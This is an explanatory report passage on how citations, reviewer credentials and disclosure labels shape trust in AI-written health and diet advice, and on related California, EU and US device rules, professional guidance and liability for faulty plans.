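*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports a direct test of how citations affect trust. Participants received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the citations and how much they trusted each answer.

People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Many of them must have treated the presence of a source as evidence, regardless of its content. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because people who already have doubts are more likely to check.

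Readers may also trust a text more when it merely mentions well-known institutions. In *How do patients with high cardiovascular risk evaluate online health information*, some patients trusted a low-quality article because it named reputable organisations. One said that studies from Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge would of course impress people. Participants noticed the article's bias, but the university names made them hesitate to reject it.

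Clinicians can make this mistake too. In the skin disease experiment described in the previous section, most physicians who thought a citation supported the assistant's wrong answer gave up their own correct one.

Putting the source text beside the answer saves people from opening a link, but they still have to compare the two. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* with 338 students and then 563 people recruited online. Each participant saw a patient's original discharge instructions next to an AI version. For half of the participants, the researchers had changed critical medical details in three places.

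In both experiments, people trusted the correct versions more, so at least some noticed the errors. But among those who said they relied heavily on AI in general, trust depended less on whether the version was correct. In the second experiment, trust in the correct version was about 0.2 points higher among people with average reliance on AI. The published coefficients imply that this difference disappeared for people whose reliance was only about 0.4 points above average.

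Part of that pattern may come from the questionnaire, which measured both reliance on AI and trust by how much people agreed with statements. People who agree with almost everything would score high on both. Printing key passages in bold had no significant effect, so making a dose stand out isn't enough to get people to check it.

A health assistant should show both users and reviewers the exact line from the medicine leaflet next to the dose. It should not use a badge such as "12 sources", which could raise trust without helping anyone check the answer. The operator should also record how often users open the source passages. If few users do, the operator can't rely on them to catch citation errors, and its own tests of whether the sources support the claims must be good enough to catch them.

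### Names, badges and credentials

Older research generally finds that experts are seen as more credible than other people online. Every study in the review *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* that compared an expert with a stranger or peer found this. Research on health websites is less consistent. *The Effects of Website Traits and Medical Skepticism* points out that patients sometimes prefer advice from people without medical training, such as others with the same illness.

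Showing that an expert's account is genuine may add little to users' trust. Neely and Witkowski tested this in *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*. They showed medical experts' posts about vaccines, with or without the blue check mark for verified accounts, to 534 social media users in Florida. The mark didn't change how accurate the posts seemed, or whether people would share them or follow the author.

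Credentials may still be useful. One post's author profile already identified him as a doctor, so the check mark added little. Political views also mattered far more than the mark, and registered Republicans had much lower odds of rating the measles vaccine post as accurate. A dietitian's name on a meal plan would probably meet less resistance than a doctor's name on a post about vaccines.

In a laboratory, details about a reviewer can change people's opinions of health headlines. Monahhova, Morozova and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility*, asked 36 people to rate health headlines before and after seeing a fictional doctor's verdict of "true" or "false". A card showed each doctor's surname and initials, years of experience and star rating from patients. Both experience and star ratings affected how far participants changed their opinions, and star ratings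 had the stronger effect on how persuasive participants found the verdict.

Every verdict in that experiment was correct, so people who gave less weight to low-rated doctors were discounting good advice. Operators should therefore be careful about putting star ratings next to reviewers' names. Patients can tell if a dietitian is friendly and replies quickly, but few know whether she has set the right protein target.

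### What researchers haven't tested

No published experiment seems to have tested the same AI-written health text with a named reviewer, an anonymous reviewer and no reviewer. Landrum's experiment compared a named nurse with AI, not with an unnamed nurse. The doctors in the headline experiment all had names, so it can't show the effect of naming them. The label "medically reviewed", which is common on health websites, also doesn't seem to have been tested directly.

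Another experiment by Shekar and colleagues provides the closest evidence on justified trust. In it, 100 people read answers with randomly assigned labels. A "Doctor" label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy than an "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI" label did, but it had no significant effect on low-accuracy answers. If that difference were real, the label would have widened the gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers, which is what an operator should want. But the researchers divided the 100 people among three labels, and with groups that small, the lack of a significant effect could easily be due to chance.

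A better experiment would use four groups, one for each combination of a named or anonymous reviewer and an accurate or inaccurate plan. The inaccurate plans should contain mistakes that reviewers miss in practice. Participants would rate their trust and choose whether to follow the plan, ask a question or look for other advice. Researchers would have to tell all participants about the errors before anyone used a plan.

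Such an experiment has to be large. If each person rates one plan on a five-point scale and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, about 640 people would give a good chance of detecting a 0.2-point rise in overall trust. Detecting a 0.2-point change in the trust gap would take about 2,500, because the researchers have to compare the effect of the name on accurate plans with its effect on inaccurate ones. The number of people needed may be one reason why so few experiments measure justified trust.

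Nobody seems to have followed users over time. In most of these experiments, people judged short texts about somebody else's health. A person who has received ten good plans from the same dietitian may trust the eleventh for good reason, or may accept it without reading it. An operator could find out which by checking whether long-term users still report obvious mistakes.

### Wording a truthful label

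Until such experiments exist, operators have no good evidence about which label produces the most justified trust, but they can at least make the label accurate. A useful label includes who checked the text, what they checked, when they checked it, and the AI's role.

These examples cover arrangements from earlier sections. The names and dates are invented, and each label is truthful only if the work it describes was done.

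| What happened | Label | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A live answer with no checks | "AI wrote this answer. No health professional has read it." | Nobody qualified has checked the facts or whether they suit the user. |
| A live answer with an automated source check | "AI wrote this answer using the leaflet for your tablets, revised in March 2026. Software compared each statement with the leaflet. No health professional has read this answer." | The answer has a known source, but the software may have missed an error. |
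| An approved standard text, shown unchanged | "A pharmacist approved this wording on 3 September 2026. It is general advice, and nobody has checked whether it suits you." | A specialist has checked the text but knows nothing about the user. |
| Review of a small sample after release | "AI wrote this answer. Our clinicians read about 1 in 200 answers afterwards, so they will probably not read this one." | Sampling is unlikely to correct this answer. |
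| Review soon after release | "AI wrote this answer at 14:05. A doctor has not read it yet, but will do so by 14:20 and will message you if it needs correcting." | The user may want to wait before acting on it. |
| Anonymous sign-off | "AI drafted this plan. A registered dietitian read all seven days and the health details you gave on 5 October, and approved this version on 6 October 2026." | A specialist has reviewed the whole plan, but the user can't look her up. |
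| Named sign-off | "AI drafted this plan. Janet Pugh, registered dietitian, read all seven days and the health details you gave on 5 October. She changed two lunches and approved this version on 6 October 2026." | The user knows who approved the plan and can look her up in the public register. |
| A change after sign-off | "You replaced Thursday's dinner on 8 October. No dietitian has approved the new version of this plan." | The earlier approval no longer applies. |

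Shorter labels often leave out what, if anything, a person checked. "Medically reviewed" could mean that a doctor read the answer, or that she read an article the AI took a sentence from. "Doctor-approved AI" sounds like a doctor approved every answer, when she may only have tested the product. "Based on trusted guidelines" doesn't show whether anyone compared the answer with those guidelines.

The app should also show a reviewer's name only beside content that person has checked. Janet Pugh's approval covers the diet, so her name shouldn't appear beside a medicine dose that only a pharmacist has checked. The label should link to her registration and show users how to ask about the plan. If she can't answer questions, it should list who will.

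Even an accurate label can fail if people don't notice it. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, 137 people, about a tenth of those who finished, gave the wrong source when asked who had provided the advice. An operator can test for this by showing users an answer and asking whether a health professional has read it. If many say "yes" when none has, the label's wording or position on the screen has to change before launch.

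## Legal and professional rules on review and disclosure

Laws in California and the European Union can require some operators to tell people that AI wrote a text, but can waive this requirement once a person has reviewed it. The two laws define review differently and apply to different operators. Usually neither applies to a company that sells diet plans to the public, but other rules do.

### AB 3030: clinical messages in California

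California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers messages about a patient's health that are written by generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

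Wrigley (2024), in *California AB 3030*, found that the bill set no enforcement date, so it took effect on 1 January 2025 under California's default rule. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026.

Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The bill doesn't specify when the review must happen, but Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), a law firm's analysis, says it must come before the message is sent. On that reading, Alan's 2024 arrangement would not qualify for the exemption, because its doctors read the chatbot's messages only after patients had received them. Reviewing a sample of messages after they are sent would not qualify either.

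The bill also sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read. The physicians in Biro's simulation missed most of the faulty drafts, but a California clinic could probably have sent those messages without a disclaimer.

AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices of two or more physicians. A company that runs a diet app for the public is normally none of these. That changes if a clinic offers the app to its own patients, or if the app belongs to a telehealth service whose doctors work through a medical corporation.

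It is unclear whether a dietitian's review is enough for a clinic to omit the disclaimer. The reviewer must hold a licence or certificate under Division 2 of California's Business and Professions Code. That division protects the title "dietitian" and sets the qualifications for using it, but California does not license dietitians. They are registered by a private body, the Commission on Dietetic Registration. A clinic that relies on a dietitian's review would therefore be safer keeping the disclaimer.

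### AB 489: AI that implies a health licence

California already bans people from using certain professional titles without the right licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or functions. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice.

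A consumer diet app clearly falls within this law. The law covers every profession that Division 2 licenses or regulates, so the doubt about dietitians under AB 3030 matters much less here. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduces itself as "your dietitian" in 10,000 chats could result in 10,000 violations.

AB 489 has no exception for human review. The Medical Board of California (2025) describes the law as a ban on AI systems misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals, which suggests that accurate statements about review are allowed. Read literally, however, the law might prohibit even a truthful label, because its ban on implying that a licensed person provides the advice doesn't include the word "falsely". The label "AI drafted this plan, and a registered dietitian approved it" separates the AI's role from the dietitian's, whereas putting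 the dietitian's name and photograph on chat messages she has never read confuses the two.

Licensing boards enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction. In December 2025, the Medical Board was planning a code for tracking complaints. But California has no licensing board for dietitians, so it isn't clear who would act against a fake dietitian.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission confirms that Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under its fourth paragraph, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 50*, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

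The European Commission (2026) prepared guidelines on these duties in July and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. The guidelines help authorities apply the law, but courts can interpret it differently.

Public health counts as a matter of public interest, according to *EU AI Act update*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A cursory check isn't enough for the exception from labelling, and any material change by AI after sign-off ends the exception. If a doctor approves an article on iron deficiency and a model then shortens it for phones, dropping the warning about overdoses in children, the operator has to label the short version or have someone review it again.

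Unlike California's exception, the European one doesn't require the reviewer to hold a health licence, so an experienced editor could qualify. The operator itself can hold editorial responsibility, so it doesn't have to publish the reviewer's name.

A meal plan that a company generates for one customer doesn't inform the public, so paragraph 4 shouldn't apply to it, whether or not a dietitian has read it. The same is probably true of a private chat answer. Paragraph 4 does cover AI-written nutrition articles that the same company posts on its website.

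The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation using the AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that a company remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. A company that hires freelance dietitians to work in this way therefore can't pass the duty on to them.

Article 50(1) matters more for most diet apps. It requires the provider of a chat system to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Having a doctor supervise the chat doesn't remove this duty. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated content so that software can detect it.

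One product can trigger several of these duties, as DLA Piper (2026) shows with a financial adviser's avatar that also publishes market commentary. A diet app with a chatbot and an AI-written blog would be in a similar position. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* says the duties apply whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

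| Rule | Who has to comply | What human review changes | Consumer diet app |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | California health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices | Review by a licensed or certified provider removes the disclaimer and the contact instructions | Usually outside |
| AB 489 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI that implies a health licence | Nothing, though an accurate statement about review is probably allowed | Inside |
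| Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that people interact with directly | Nothing | Inside, if users chat with it |
| Article 50(4) | Deployers that publish AI text on matters of public interest | Substantive review and editorial responsibility together remove the duty | Outside for personal plans, inside for public articles |

An operator covered by either exception can still disclose its use of AI. For an operator with users in both places, one accurate label everywhere may be simplest.

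### When an assistant becomes a medical device

How medical device rules apply to software depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do, and regulators judge that intent from the advertising as well as the instructions. A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" doesn't help the maker much if its home page says the software will reverse diabetes.

US law excludes software from its definition of a medical device if the software only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. This normally covers software that writes weekly menus for healthy adults, but not software that writes plans to treat kidney disease. A separate exclusion covers software that supports health professionals, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information, and gives its recommendations to a professional. The professional must be able to review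 the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling the professional, in plain language, what the software is for, which patient data it used, how its logic works, what evidence supports it, and which data are missing. A screen that shows each claim beside its source passage provides some of this information, but it doesn't explain how a language model chose a particular meal. A dietitian who has six minutes to review fifty claims may still be relying mainly on the software.

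The exclusion doesn't cover recommendations that go straight to patients. An operator that sends drafts only to a dietitian therefore has a better argument for the exclusion than one whose users see the draft while they wait. Even then, a complete diet for a kidney patient may be too specific to count as support for the dietitian's decision. The 2026 guidance relaxes enforcement for software that offers a single recommendation, but only where just one option is clinically appropriate, whereas many menus could suit the same patient.

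The EU also excludes general lifestyle software from its device rules. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale. EU law has no equivalent exclusion for tools whose basis a professional can check.

### What professional bodies ask of dietitians

Professional bodies can set rules or expectations for dietitians but have no power over the company that runs the app. A dietitian may therefore have to refuse a workload that her employer can legally request.

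*Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2024), from the College of Health and Care Professionals of BC, allows dietitians in British Columbia to use AI for meal plans if they review and refine the results. They should ask for the references behind an AI answer and judge whether these are relevant, sound and current. They shouldn't base a decision on AI alone. The college also asks them to consider whether AI has inflated their sense of competence. A draft that looks expert could tempt a dietitian to approve a diet outside their scope of practice. The Q&A does not instruct dietitians to tell clients that AI drafted their plan.

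In the United Kingdom, the British Dietetic Association's *Digital Vision* lists meal plans among the common uses of AI in dietetics. It asks the responsible professional to monitor the AI regularly for accuracy and effectiveness, and says that professionals remain accountable. The association represents dietitians but doesn't license them, so the document is guidance. The association's article for the public, *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?* (Ludlam-Raine, 2025), is firmer and says that AI is a reasonable starting point but should never replace personalised advice from a registered dietitian.

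The Turkish Dietetic Association's 2026 position paper goes furthest. As Göz and colleagues report, it treats AI output in the dietary treatment of disease as a draft and leaves the final judgement to the dietitian. It also calls for mandatory oversight in high-risk groups, such as people with kidney disease or diabetes. Leaving the final judgement to a dietitian means that someone has to read each diet, whereas the monitoring of general accuracy that the British document calls for could be done with samples.

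### Who is liable for a faulty plan

Suppose a dietitian approves a plan that recommends a potassium-based salt substitute to a man who takes ramipril. His potassium rises and he spends a week in hospital.

Some of the law here is fairly settled. A dietitian who approves a plan for a particular patient, with access to his health data, probably owes him a professional duty of care. In most countries, a court would ask whether she did what a reasonably careful dietitian would have done. If her screen showed that he took ramipril, she would struggle to defend the approval. If nobody had asked him about his medicines, the main issue would be the operator's questionnaire. Employers are usually also liable for their employees' negligence, but their liability for freelancers is less certain.

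Under another California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the plan didn't cause the harm. That would be hard in the ramipril case, where potassium rose within days, but much easier if the plan contained too much protein and a patient's kidneys declined over five years, as they might have done anyway.

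The biggest open question is how much care a reviewer must take with an AI draft. No court seems to have ruled on a specialist who approved a faulty AI-written diet. A reviewer could argue, with support from the experiments on error detection, that most of her colleagues would also have missed the error. The patient could reply that six minutes was too short for a proper review. That argument may be stronger against the operator that set the quota than against the dietitian who followed it.

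An operator's own tests could become evidence in a patient's lawsuit. If the operator planted errors to test its reviewers, found that they missed 70% of dangerous mistakes, and left the quota unchanged, the patient's lawyer would certainly want to see the results. Skipping such tests would not protect the operator, because the lawyer could ask why it never checked whether its review worked.

Naming the dietitian makes it easier to complain about her, but leaving her unnamed probably doesn't reduce her duty. A court can usually order the operator to identify her. It is much less clear what she owes to readers of a standard text she approved once for an unknown audience.

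Injured users may also be able to claim under product liability law. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Claimants will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not negligence. However, the directive does not treat information as a product, and a meal plan could be seen as information.

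An Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper didn't make the paper a defective product. An approved text that an app shows unchanged seems quite similar to that column. A plan that software calculated from a user's own data seems more like the output of a faulty machine, and courts will have to decide which comparison fits.

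### A plan that crosses a border

A dietitian registered in British Columbia signs a diet for a woman in California who has kidney disease. The app belongs to a Canadian company.

North American regulators generally treat care as taking place where the patient is, so the dietitian must be legally allowed to treat patients in California. Anyone there may give general nutrition advice, but for dietary treatment of a disease, state law provides for registered dietitians to give it on referral from a prescriber. Her Canadian registration alone probably doesn't make her a registered dietitian under California law. In many other US states she would need a state licence.

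AB 3030 doesn't bind the Canadian company, since it is neither a clinic nor a medical practice. If a California clinic sent the woman the same plan, the law would apply. The clinic would still need to include the disclaimer even if the fully qualified dietitian had reviewed the plan carefully, because she has no licence or certificate under California's Division 2 and her review wouldn't meet the exception.

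AB 489 is a risk for the company in either case. The words "registered dietitian" could imply a qualification that California recognises. "Registered with the College of Health and Care Professionals of British Columbia" is more accurate, but the wording doesn't give her the right to treat the woman. She also remains answerable to her own college, and her insurance may not cover patients in the United States.

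If the woman lived in Germany, the AI Act would apply even though the company is Canadian, because she would be using the system's output in the EU. Article 50(4) wouldn't require a label on her private plan, but the company would have to make clear that the app's chatbot is AI. A Canadian dietitian could treat her only if German law allowed it.

The EU's directive on cross-border healthcare treats telemedicine between member states as taking place where the provider is established, the opposite of the North American approach. Irish professional rules would therefore govern an Irish dietitian's work for a patient in Germany.

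For treatment plans, the operator's safest course is to assign a reviewer who is allowed to practise where the user is, and to hold the plan if no such reviewer is available. The operator has to ask users where they are, because a billing address may not match their current location. A Canadian customer who spends November to March in Arizona may need a different reviewer for those months.
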